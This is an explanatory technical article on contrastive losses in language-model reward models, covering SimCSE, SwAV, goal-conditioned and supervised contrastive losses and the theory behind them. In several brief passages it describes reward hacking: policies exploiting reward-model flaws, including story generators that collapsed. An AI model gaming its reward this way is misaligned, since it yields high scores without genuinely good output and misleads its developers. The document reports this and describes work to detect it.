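# Contrastive learning for reward models: separating good from bad responses and steering outputs

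## Reward models and contrastive learning: the background

A reward model is a language model with an added output that gives a prompt and a response a single score. Developers train it on human judgements about which responses are better, then use its scores to train another language model or to choose among several responses. Contrastive learning trains a neural network to represent matched items similarly and mismatched items differently. Since 2024 researchers have combined the two by adding a contrastive loss to reward model training, so that the representations of good responses are close to one another and far from those of bad ones. They hope this will make the scores more accurate and the representations useful for other tasks, such as detecting a failing solution before a language model has finished writing it.

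### Scores from comparisons

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a text predictor into an assistant. The feedback is mostly comparisons, because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to copy (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

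To collect a comparison, a developer typically samples two responses to a prompt from a model already trained on written demonstrations, then has a person pick one. The preferred and rejected responses form a preference pair. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second response.

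These labels are noisy. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers, where random choice would give 50%. They also trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, and for about a quarter of the pairs, the models' average score was higher for the response the labeller had rejected. In other pairs, the two responses hardly differ. For example, when a user requested help with an outdoor running routine, one response was a question about what kind of running the user was interested in, and the other was about what kind of program. The ten models scored the two almost equally.

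A reward model has two parts, a feature extractor and a reward head. The feature extractor is a language model without the final layer that predicts the next word. It reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each one, called the hidden state. In 7-billion-parameter models such as LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B, this vector has 4,096 numbers. Each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so only the last one reflects the whole response. The reward head, often a single linear layer, turns that last hidden state into the score. It has no other input, so the score cannot reflect a distinction that is missing from the hidden state.

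Training uses the pairwise loss, which comes from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ converts the gap between the two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response. Suppose the preferred response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training adjusts the reward head and the language model together to reduce the average loss. The loss depends only on the gap, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. A score therefore has no absolute meaning, and nothing in the loss puts the scores for different prompts on a common scale.

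The main use of the scores is to train a policy, which is the name for the language model that produces the responses. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is usually the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

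$$r(x,y) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved, and η sets the weight of the penalty. Without a constraint like this, the policy may start producing text on which the reward model is unreliable and get high scores through the reward model's flaws, which is called reward hacking.

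Developers can also use reward scores to select among sampled responses without reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that samples eight responses per prompt and uses an off-the-shelf reward model to pick the best and worst, which form a new preference pair without a human labeller.

### What the pairwise loss leaves open

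A mathematical solution may run to forty lines and go wrong on the fifth. The pairwise loss applies to a single score at the end, so it gives no direct information about line five. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) measured the effect in seven reward models with the usual training, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. When they scored the complete text, they ranked the preferred response first in 84% to 94% of pairs. When they scored the responses at the halfway point, they did so in 48% to 60% of pairs, which is close to chance.

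Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the decisive difference may come in the second half. But when Nikulkov added loss terms that tie the intermediate outputs to the final score, accuracy at the midpoint rose from 60.1% to 88.9% for the largest model, though by only about five points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. On a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers with a 10 where the 8 should be, the ordinary reward model's output fluctuates from token to token, while the retrained model's output falls sharply at the wrong number.

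A second complaint is about the hidden states themselves. Wang and colleagues took the features that an ordinary reward model computes for preferred and rejected responses and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a common technique for flattening high-dimensional vectors. The two groups overlapped heavily. This is weak evidence on its own, because t-SNE distorts distances and a model can rank responses well despite the overlap. The ranking depends only on the score gap, which for a linear reward head with weights $w$ is $w \cdot (h_{\text{preferred}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$, where $h$ is the last hidden state. The loss falls as long as the two hidden states differ in the right direction along $w$. Unlike a contrastive loss, it doesn't directly constrain how they are arranged in the thousands of other dimensions.

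### Contrastive learning and InfoNCE

A contrastive loss compares an item, called the anchor, with a positive that should match it and negatives that should not. The designer decides what counts as a match. For example, two crops of the same photograph can be a match. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) describes a chess program in which two positions match if a conventional chess engine gives them nearly equal winning chances.

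The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors, not on their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The best-known contrastive loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Their version scored matches with a learned function. The form now common, which *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) also uses, has cosine similarity in that place. For an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ and negatives $n_1, \dots, n_K$:

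$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(a,p)/\tau}}{e^{s(a,p)/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s(a,n_k)/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the probability of picking the positive from the set of candidates. The temperature τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect this probability.

Suppose one positive and two negatives have similarities to the anchor of 0.8, 0 and −0.6, and τ is 0.5. The exponentials are 4.95, 1.00 and 0.30, so the positive has a probability of 4.95/6.25, or 0.79, and the loss is 0.23. If the first negative's similarity rises to 0.7, the positive's probability falls to 0.53 and the loss rises to 0.63. Training lowers the loss by making the anchor more similar to the positive and less similar to the negatives, and it pushes the closest negative away most strongly.

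With a single negative, InfoNCE reduces to $-\log \sigma\big((s(a,p) - s(a,n))/\tau\big)$, which is the pairwise loss with similarities in place of scores. The main novelty of using it in a reward model is therefore that the loss acts on whole hidden states instead of the single score the head computes from them.

A simple linear layer can extract a lot of information from vectors learned by contrastive training. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network with InfoNCE on 100 hours of unlabeled speech, then fitted a linear classifier to its vectors. The classifier identified which of 251 people was speaking 97.4% of the time, compared with 98.5% for a network trained entirely with labels. The gap was larger for identifying speech sounds, at 64.6% against 74.6%. How useful the vectors are therefore depends a good deal on the property one wants to predict, which for a reward model is the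 quality of a response.

### From story critiques to reward models

The first use of contrastive learning for rewards on text had no reward head. CARP, a model from 2021, has two encoders, one for story passages and one for critiques. It was trained on 1,378,696 passages, each with a critique written about it. Positive pairs matched a passage with its own critique, and negative pairs matched it with a critique of another story. In *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues (2022) then used CARP's similarity score as the reward. They described the desired property in words, scored how well each generated passage matched the description, and used PPO to train a 750-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on those scores.

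Training the story generator with CARP as the reward gave uneven results. In some early runs the generator collapsed after exploiting flaws in the reward, and in others it learned nothing. Castricato and colleagues attributed this to a weak signal, with too many scores in the middle of the range. They sorted critiques into a small set of labels and retrained CARP to separate them. In a study with human participants, the resulting story model captured the requested properties better than prompting GPT-NeoX-20B, a model more than twenty times its size.

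Contrastive learning for reward models also has roots in robotics and games. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, an agent has to reach a given target situation. Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues showed in 2022 that contrastive learning can train such an agent. A network learns similar representations for a state and action and for the later states on the same path. The similarity between a state and action and a goal then estimates how promising the action is. The approach succeeded on manipulation and navigation tasks.

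Two 2024 papers brought contrastive losses into reward models themselves. In January, Wang and colleagues borrowed the SimCSE loss from work on sentence representations. Later that year, in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) applied the goal-conditioned idea to text, treating later tokens of a preferred response as the goal. Their employer, Scale AI, says the motive was that methods that judge only the finished output catch missteps too late to correct them.

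### AUROC and majority voting

Much of the evidence on these models comes from mathematics, where a solution is either correct or incorrect. One recurring measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a random correct response scores above a random incorrect one. If two correct solutions score 2.1 and 0.4 and two incorrect ones score 1.0 and −0.5, the correct solution scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

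AUROC differs from pairwise accuracy, which is the share of preference pairs in which the preferred response scores higher. In their main comparison, Nath and colleagues compute AUROC from one response per problem, so correct solutions to some problems are compared with incorrect solutions to others. The pairwise loss only compares responses to the same problem. A reward model could therefore order every pair correctly and still have a mediocre AUROC because it scores all responses to easy-looking prompts too high. Improving one measure may not improve the other.

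Majority voting samples many solutions to a problem and takes the most frequent final answer, without using a reward model. It helps because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Nath and colleagues sampled 50 solutions per problem on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and found that 40.2% of the samples were correct but the majority vote was correct on 55.6% of problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, 74.9% of samples and 84.8% of votes were correct. Any method that uses a reward model to discard samples has to beat majority voting.

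### Trained reward models in 2026

Mathematics is also where the need for a learned reward has shrunk most. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, or run code against tests, with very little compute and the same result each time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a policy can exploit flaws in a learned score. Open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way, so trained reward models are still used for it. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training first with automatic checks and last with RLHF, which is meant to improve instruction-following and general interaction quality. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the company collected new preference data and trained a separate chat specialist, mainly by RLHF.

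Increasingly, however, these pipelines use generative reward models, which write out an assessment before giving a score. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) assesses the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, rates each for helpfulness and then ranks them. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones and reduce the risk of reward hacking. The Chinese company DeepSeek has gone furthest, with *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reporting that it replaced scalar reward models with the policy itself as the judge.

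The contrastive methods of 2024 were designed for scalar models with a reward head, so this shift limits where they apply. Scalar models still need less compute because they produce a score without writing any text, and they are still used for tasks that require many quick judgements or have little data. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a scalar model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained using a set of 1,130 human-labelled examples, that scores candidate plans for repairing damage on a computer.

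## How a contrastive loss is added to a reward model

Adding a contrastive loss to a reward model means adding a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} + \text{weight} \times \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}$$

The pairwise loss is computed from the scores, and the contrastive loss from the hidden states used to produce them. Both losses update the same network. The contrastive loss is used only during training, so the finished model has the same layers as an ordinary reward model and takes the same compute to score a response.

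The hard part is choosing which vectors should match. Wang and colleagues tried SimCSE and a method from image research, neither of which uses the preference labels. Nath and colleagues take their matching vectors from within the preferred response. A third option, from image classification, assigns every example to a class and matches all examples in the same class.

### SimCSE: one response, encoded twice

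Cropping or flipping a photograph gives a second version to pair it with, but a small edit to a text can change its meaning. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) instead passes each unedited sentence through the network twice with dropout switched on. Dropout is a standard training technique that sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero on each pass, so the two passes give slightly different vectors for the same sentence. These vectors form the positive pair. The loss is InfoNCE, and the negatives are the other sentences in the batch, the group of examples the network processes in one training step.

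The method depends on dropout noise, even though the noise is slight. Gao and colleagues trained BERT, an early Google language model, on a million Wikipedia sentences, then compared its similarity scores for sentence pairs with human ratings of how close the pairs were in meaning. The rank correlation was 0.825, but it fell to 0.759 when they also deleted a word and to 0.436 when both passes zeroed the same internal values. Zeroing the same values makes the two vectors identical, so their similarity is always 1. Training can then lower the loss only by pushing different sentences apart, and this included sentences that people had rated as nearly equivalent.

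Wang and colleagues applied SimCSE to a reward model built on Llama 2 7B. Each text is a prompt with a response, and the network encodes it twice with a dropout rate of 5%. They computed the pairwise loss on the original texts and their second encodings, then added the SimCSE loss with a weight β of 1. They used batches of 16 preference pairs instead of the 32 used in ordinary training, so the number of encodings per step stayed the same.

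The SimCSE term treats preferred and rejected responses alike. In a batch of 16 pairs, a preferred response has 31 negatives: the rejected response to its own prompt and the 30 responses to other prompts, 15 of which are preferred. The SimCSE term therefore pushes preferred responses away from each other as well as from rejected ones. Only the pairwise loss carries information about which response is better.

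Even so, the contrastive term can help separate the two responses to a prompt, because InfoNCE pushes hardest on the closest negative. Suppose a preferred response has a similarity of 0.95 to its second encoding, 0.90 to the rejected response, and 0.3 and 0.2 to two responses to another prompt. With a temperature of 0.1, the softmax probabilities are 0.62, 0.38, 0.0009 and 0.0003. The push on each negative is proportional to its probability, so nearly all of it falls on the rejected response. This case is typical because two responses to one prompt usually have more in common than responses to different prompts.

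### Comparing differences instead of responses

Wang and colleagues also tried applying the contrastive loss to the difference between the two responses, because the pairwise loss itself depends on a difference. For each pair, they subtracted the response vectors to get $d = h_{\text{preferred}} - h_{\text{rejected}}$ and put both $d$ and $-d$ into the batch.

In this version, swapping the labels of a pair turns $d$ into $-d$ and $-d$ into $d$, so the batch contains the same two vectors as before. The contrastive term again does not depend on which response people preferred.

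The SimCSE loss also favours differences from separate pairs that are perpendicular to one another. For a difference $d_1$, the negatives include both $d_2$ and $-d_2$ from any other pair. If the cosine similarity of $d_1$ and $d_2$ is $s$, these two negatives add $e^{s/\tau} + e^{-s/\tau}$ to the denominator, and that sum is smallest when $s$ is 0. A linear reward head, however, has to make $w \cdot d$ positive with the same weights $w$ for every pair, which is easiest when the differences point in similar directions.

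A reward head can still rank every pair correctly when SimCSE pushes the difference vectors apart. If 16 difference vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, each has a cosine similarity of 0.25 to their sum, so a reward head pointing along the sum would rank all 16 pairs correctly. But the direction they share would be only a small part of each difference, so applying SimCSE to differences discourages the model from learning a single strong direction for "better".

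### SwAV: matching through clusters

SwAV, short for swapping assignments between views, compares vectors indirectly, by way of clusters. Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, designed it for images because comparing every image with every other takes a lot of compute. The network learns K vectors $c_1, \dots, c_K$, one for the centre of each cluster. (Caron and colleagues call these vectors prototypes. They have nothing to do with the prototypes used for steering, which are averages of good examples.)

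The method starts from two versions of the same input, with vectors $h_t$ and $h_s$, and makes two calculations for each. The first is a prediction, a softmax over the vector's similarity to the K centres:

$$p_t^{(k)} = \frac{e^{h_t \cdot c_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k'} e^{h_t \cdot c_{k'}/\tau}}$$

The second is an assignment $q_t$, which also divides the input among the clusters but must give every cluster an equal share of the batch. Without that requirement, the network could assign every input to one cluster and predict that assignment perfectly. An iterative procedure rescales the assignments until the shares are equal, and Caron and colleagues found that three rounds were enough.

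The loss then swaps the two versions. The prediction from one has to match the assignment of the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SwAV}} = -\sum_k q_s^{(k)} \log p_t^{(k)} - \sum_k q_t^{(k)} \log p_s^{(k)}$$

Suppose there are two clusters and the second version's assignment is (0.8, 0.2). The first sum adds 0.53 to the loss if the prediction from the first version is (0.7, 0.3), and 1.03 if it is (0.3, 0.7). Training adjusts the vectors and the cluster centres together until both versions are assigned to the same clusters.

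In the reward model, the two versions are again two dropout passes over the same text. Wang and colleagues used 50 clusters and a β of 0.1 for responses, and 20 clusters and a β of 0.5 for differences. This loss does not use the preference labels either, so it does not penalize placing a preferred response and the rejected response to the same prompt in the same cluster. Differences are more constrained, because a cluster centre close to $d$ is far from $-d$, so the two directions of a clear preference tend to fall into different clusters.

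Reward models train on small batches, and Caron and colleagues point out that a batch with too few examples can't be divided equally among the clusters. To fix this, they store about 3,000 vectors from earlier batches and include them when computing the assignments. A batch of 16 preference pairs contains only 32 responses, fewer than the 50 clusters, so it needs a similar fix.

The weights β are a poor guide to how much each version changes the reward model, because the losses are on different scales. A network that spreads its predictions evenly over 50 clusters has a SwAV loss of 7.8, or 0.78 after multiplying by a weight of 0.1. With 20 clusters and a weight of 0.5, the weighted loss is 3.0. For comparison, the pairwise loss for two equal scores is 0.69.

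### The goal-conditioned loss

Nath and colleagues compare individual tokens rather than whole responses. In their version of goal-conditioned learning, the present state is the response up to some token, and the goal is a later point in a good response. For each preference pair, training works as follows:

1. The reward model reads the prompt with the preferred response and the prompt with the rejected one. The pairwise loss needs both passes anyway. They yield a hidden state for every token.
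2. The training code draws two random tokens from the preferred response, $i$ and a later one $j$. Their hidden states are the positive pair.
3. It draws a token $m$ from anywhere in the preferred response, independently of $i$, and a token $n$ from anywhere in the rejected response. Their hidden states are the negative pair.
4. It computes the cosine similarity of each pair, $f^+$ and $f^-$, and puts each through the sigmoid function σ.

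The contrastive term is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{goal}} = -\log \sigma(f^+) - \log\big(1 - \sigma(f^-)\big)$$

and the total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{goal}}$, with λ set to 0.5 after a small sweep.

Both the preprint and the published NeurIPS version omit the minus signs from the contrastive term, yet add it to a loss that training minimises. Minimising the term as printed would make positive pairs less similar and negative pairs more similar. The omission is almost certainly a notation error, because the text describes the opposite aim and the printed expression matches an earlier formula in the paper that makes sense as a quantity to maximise.

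Nath and colleagues illustrate the sampling with a problem in which Alice has 10 apples and gives away 2. The preferred response subtracts and gets 8, while the rejected response adds and gets 12. For the positive pair, training might sample "ten" as the earlier token and "remove" as the later one, both from the preferred response, and the loss makes their hidden states more similar. For the negative pair, it might sample "ten" again and "add" from the rejected response, and the loss makes their hidden states less similar.

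The model computes the hidden state at "ten" before it has read "remove". To become similar to later hidden states, this state has to contain information that helps predict how the solution will continue. This way, a label for the whole response directly affects hidden states in the middle of it. Two random tokens of a response are on average a third of its length apart, so many matches span a long stretch of text.

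#### A worked example

Suppose the positive pair has a cosine similarity of 0.6, the negative pair has one of −0.2, and the preferred response scores 1.0 higher than the rejected one.

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Positive pair | −log σ(0.6) = −log 0.646 | 0.44 |
| Negative pair | −log(1 − σ(−0.2)) = −log 0.550 | 0.60 |
| Contrastive term | 0.44 + 0.60 | 1.04 |
| Pairwise term | −log σ(1.0) = −log 0.731 | 0.31 |
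| Total | 0.31 + 0.5 × 1.04 | 0.83 |

Training can lower this total in three ways. Raising the positive similarity to 0.7 reduces it by about 0.017, lowering the negative similarity to −0.3 reduces it by about 0.022, and widening the score gap to 1.1 reduces it by about 0.026. With λ at 0.5, neither part of the loss dominates in this example.

The contrastive term never gets near zero. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, and the loss does not scale them by a temperature, so the sigmoid's output stays between 0.27 and 0.73. The term's minimum is 0.63, when the two vectors in the positive pair point in the same direction and the two in the negative pair point in opposite directions. Its maximum is 2.63.

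This differs from InfoNCE, which depends only on how much closer the positive is than the negatives. If the positive pair has a similarity of 0.95 and the single negative pair has 0.75, the InfoNCE loss at a temperature of 0.05 is 0.02, so there is almost nothing left to learn. The goal-conditioned loss is 1.46, slightly worse than the 1.39 it would be if both similarities were 0. Training on this loss continues to lower the negative pair's similarity until the tokens of the rejected response point away from those of the preferred one.

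That matters because the hidden states of language models tend to be similar to begin with. Gao and colleagues describe earlier findings that these states occupy a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have vectors pointing in roughly the same direction. A loss that only compared similarities could leave the cone in place. The goal-conditioned loss penalises this narrow cone and makes a similarity of 0 the natural midpoint between match and mismatch.

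The same property makes the loss higher if the network merely recognises which response a token comes from. Suppose it gave each response its own direction, based on style or variable names, with different responses perpendicular to each other. Positive pairs would have a similarity of 1 and negative pairs 0, for a loss of 1.01. To approach 0.63, the two responses to a prompt have to point in opposite directions. The network encodes each response without reading the other, so it can do this only with features that reliably differ between preferred and rejected responses. These include quality, but also anything that correlates with it in the training data, such as length.

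#### What the sampling costs and saves

The contrastive loss uses no labels beyond the preference pairs. The other way to train on intermediate steps is to have people label each sentence or step, which Nath and colleagues consider too expensive in many cases. The loss also takes little compute, since it compares at most four hidden states per preference pair, which the reward model has already produced.

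The drawback is that the labels for individual tokens are crude. If a rejected solution goes wrong on its fifth line, the draw may pick a token from the first four lines, and the loss will push that hidden state away from the preferred response even though the text so far is correct. In the extreme case, both responses share an opening, so their hidden states are identical at each position in it. If the draw picks the same one of these positions in both responses, the negative pair has a similarity of 1, which training cannot reduce.

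Individual draws are therefore noisy, and the method relies on many of them. For mathematics, Nath and colleagues trained for one pass over 257,584 preference pairs from 12,518 problems. Each preference pair supplied only one positive and one negative pair of tokens, but each problem appeared about 20 times with different solutions. Correct opening steps occur in both preferred and rejected responses, so the pushes against them should partly cancel, while pushes against steps that occur mainly in wrong solutions are not offset in this way.

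### From the loss to a score for every token

In training, the goal is a later token of the same preferred response. When the finished model judges a new response, nobody knows how a good response to that prompt would continue, so the goal has to come from somewhere else. For mathematics, Nath and colleagues pass every preferred response in the training set through the trained reward model, take the hidden state at the final token of each and average them:

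$$h_g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{preferred}} h(y)$$

This is the goal state, a single vector that serves for all problems. Then every token $t$ of a new response gets a similarity score, the cosine similarity between its hidden state $h_t$ and $h_g$. (Nath and colleagues call it a Q-value, a term from reinforcement learning whose fit here is debatable.)

Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of 4,096, and three preferred responses ended in the states (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 0). The goal state is their mean, (2, 1). A token with the hidden state (1, 1) has a similarity score of 0.95, and one with (−1, 1) has a score of −0.32. If the second token followed the first in a solution, the drop would suggest that something had gone wrong between them.

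The model now outputs the usual reward score and a curve of similarity scores, with one score per token. It computes all the similarity scores in a single forward pass over the response. These scores can also be used on unfinished text.

Comparing a token with the mean is close to comparing it with each example separately and averaging the results. If all the final hidden states had the same length, the similarity score would be the token's average cosine similarity to them, multiplied by a constant. But their lengths vary, and the formula averages the raw vectors, so longer ones have more weight.

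For steering, the goal state is a prototype made from only 20 responses. Nath and colleagues chose these from the highly rated examples in HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity. The method needs no extra labels for training or for the mathematics goal state, but a prototype for a particular quality needs a handful of examples that someone has judged to have it. Changing the goal requires computing a new average but no retraining.

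The training loss compares tokens of responses to the same prompt, so it does not directly make good solutions to different problems resemble one another. But the goal state averages over good solutions to thousands of problems, and is useful only if those solutions are similar. The pairwise loss may supply some of this similarity, because a linear reward head scores all responses along the same direction. Nath and colleagues acknowledge this discrepancy between training and use, and suggest looking for more precise goal states.

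### The supervised contrastive loss

A more direct way to bring good responses together is to treat "good" and "bad" as classes. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, developed the standard loss for this, for image classification. For an anchor $i$, every other item in the batch with the same label is a positive, and every item with a different label is a negative:

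$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{s(z_i, z_p)/\tau}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{s(z_i, z_a)/\tau}}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the set of positives, $|P(i)|$ is their number, and the sum in the denominator covers every example in the batch except the anchor. When there is only one positive, the formula is InfoNCE.

Suppose an anchor has similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to two positives and 0.1 to a negative, and τ is 0.5. The softmax probabilities are 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the two positives' probabilities, 0.50 and 1.30, which is 0.90. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the lowest possible loss with two positives is 0.69, when each has a probability of one half. Here the nearby positive is above one half and the distant one is below it, so training pulls the anchor towards the distant one.

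The position of the logarithm matters a lot. Khosla and colleagues also tried averaging the probabilities of the positives and then taking the logarithm. In that version, the pull towards a positive is proportional to its current probability, so the nearby positive attracts the anchor more than twice as strongly as the distant one, and the class stays loosely connected. On ImageNet, a large image classification benchmark, accuracy was 78.7% with the logarithm inside the sum and 67.4% with it outside.

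Khosla and colleagues applied the contrastive loss to the output of a small extra network, discarded that network after training, and then fitted a classifier to the frozen vectors that had been its input. The reward model designs of 2024 apply the loss directly to the hidden state that feeds the reward head and train everything at once. This is simpler, but the score cannot reflect any information that the contrastive loss removes from that state.

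*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the supervised contrastive loss to detect reward hacking. The loss is used to train a separate "auditor" network on a frozen reward model's hidden states, with "genuine" and "exploit" as the classes.

### What counts as a match

The designs differ most in the pairs they compare:

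| Design | Positive pair | Negatives | Labels in the contrastive term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE on responses | Two encodings of one response | All other responses in the batch | None |
| SimCSE on differences | Two encodings of one difference | Its reverse, and all other differences in both directions | None |
| SwAV | Two encodings of one response or difference | None directly; equal cluster shares prevent collapse | None |
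| Goal-conditioned | An earlier and a later token of one preferred response | A token of the preferred and a token of the rejected response to the same prompt | Which response people preferred |
| Supervised contrastive | Any two items of the same class | All items of other classes | The class of every item |

Only the supervised loss directly pulls good responses to different prompts together, and it also pulls bad ones together. The goal-conditioned loss never uses two tokens of a rejected response as a positive pair, so bad responses can scatter as long as they are far from the good ones. That seems reasonable for mathematics, where there are many unrelated ways to get a problem wrong.

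Classes require labels with an absolute meaning. "Correct" and "incorrect" have one, but "preferred" only means better than one particular alternative, so the preferred response to a difficult prompt may be worse than the rejected response to an easy one. For the two nearly equal questions about a running routine, a supervised loss would group one with every good response in the batch and the other with every bad one. The goal-conditioned loss would also push the two questions apart, but it would not imply anything about how either compares with responses to other prompts.

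Gao and colleagues tested a compromise that labels sentences relative to one another instead of assigning them to classes. In their supervised version of SimCSE, each anchor sentence has a positive that follows from it and an additional negative that contradicts it. Adding the contradictions raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.849 to 0.862. Preference data has a similar structure, with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, but Wang and colleagues adopted the version of SimCSE without labels.

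A contrastive loss can also use positives without negatives. *Right Makes Might* (2026) adds such a loss to the policy instead of the reward model. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and the loss raises the average cosine similarity between the correct solutions' hidden states at the token just before the final answer. Problems with fewer than two correct solutions are skipped. Similarity between correct solutions is only about 0.4 during the reasoning but above 0.9 in the answer itself, which leaves little room to increase it there. On its own, a loss without negatives could reach its optimum by making all hidden states identical. In a policy, the same hidden states are also used to predict the next token, which should discourage this. In a reward model, the pairwise loss would have to prevent it.

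## What theory says the loss teaches

Nath and colleagues call their similarity score a Q-value and describe it as proportional to expected future reward. They base this claim on a theorem about agents that try to reach a goal, such as a robot arm pushing a puck to a target. The theorem is sound, but the language version of the loss doesn't meet several of the theorem's conditions, so the score is easier to defend as a comparison between good and bad responses than as a forecast of reward.

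### The theorem about Q-functions

In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied agents whose only aim is to reach a goal state $g$. The reward for a step was $(1-\gamma)$ times the probability that the next state is $g$.

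With this reward, the Q-function is itself a probability:

$$Q_g(s,a) = p(\text{future state} = g \mid s, a)$$

The "future state" is the state at a random later time, and nearer times are more likely. With the γ of 0.99 that Eysenbach and colleagues used, it is about 100 steps ahead on average. In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token.

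The training loss is $-\log\sigma(f^+) - \log(1-\sigma(f^-))$, the form that Nath and colleagues later adopted. The critic $f$ takes a state, an action and a possible goal and outputs a number. In a positive pair, the goal is a later state from the same trajectory. In a negative pair, it is a state from a random trajectory, so each goal appears as often as it does in the data as a whole.

The proof takes only a few lines. Fix a state, an action and a goal, and write $A = p(g \mid s,a)$ for how often this goal follows them and $B = p(g)$ for how often it occurs overall. The average loss from this combination is proportional to

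$$-A \log \sigma(f) - B \log(1-\sigma(f))$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(f) = A/(A+B)$, and therefore

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log\frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)} = \log Q_g(s,a) - \log p(g)$$

The last term depends on the goal but not on the action, so the best critic ranks actions in the same order as the Q-function. Suppose a goal makes up 1% of all states, and one action leads to it with probability 6% and another with 2%. The critic's values are log(6%/1%) = log 6 = 1.79 and log(2%/1%) = log 2 = 0.69, so the agent should take the first action.

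The result holds only if the critic can take any value and the negatives come from the overall distribution. It describes the average of the policies that produced the data, which may be much worse than the best policy for a given goal. Under InfoNCE, the best critic includes an extra term that can depend on the action, so it may rank actions incorrectly. Eysenbach and colleagues added a penalty to keep that term nearly constant.

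The theorem is still used in robotics and simulated control. In *Three Steps at a Time*, Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of critic to rank sequences of actions. They found that scoring three actions at once worked much better than scoring one, in part because a single action carries little information about the goal. Language reward models have less of this problem because the hidden state at a token also reflects all the text before it.

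### Good responses against bad ones

The same proof works for the loss of Nath and colleagues, but $B$ means something else. Their negative comes from the rejected response to the same prompt. For a token $u$ of the preferred response and another hidden state $g$, an unrestricted critic would learn

$$f^*(u,g) = \log\frac{p(g \mid \text{same preferred response as } u)}{p(g \mid \text{rejected response})}$$

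This is the log of how many times more likely $g$ is to occur in preferred responses than in rejected ones. It can differ a lot from the chance of reaching $g$. In the problem about Alice's apples, nearly every solution might begin by noting that there are 10 apples. The Q-function for that state would be high, but the log ratio would be about 0 because bad solutions reach it as often as good ones. A subtraction step that occurs in 60% of preferred solutions and 20% of rejected ones would have a log ratio of log 3, or 1.10.

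This is arguably the more useful quantity for a reward model. Nath and colleagues also tried taking negatives from arbitrary responses, which is closer to the theorem's condition, and the reward model was less accurate.

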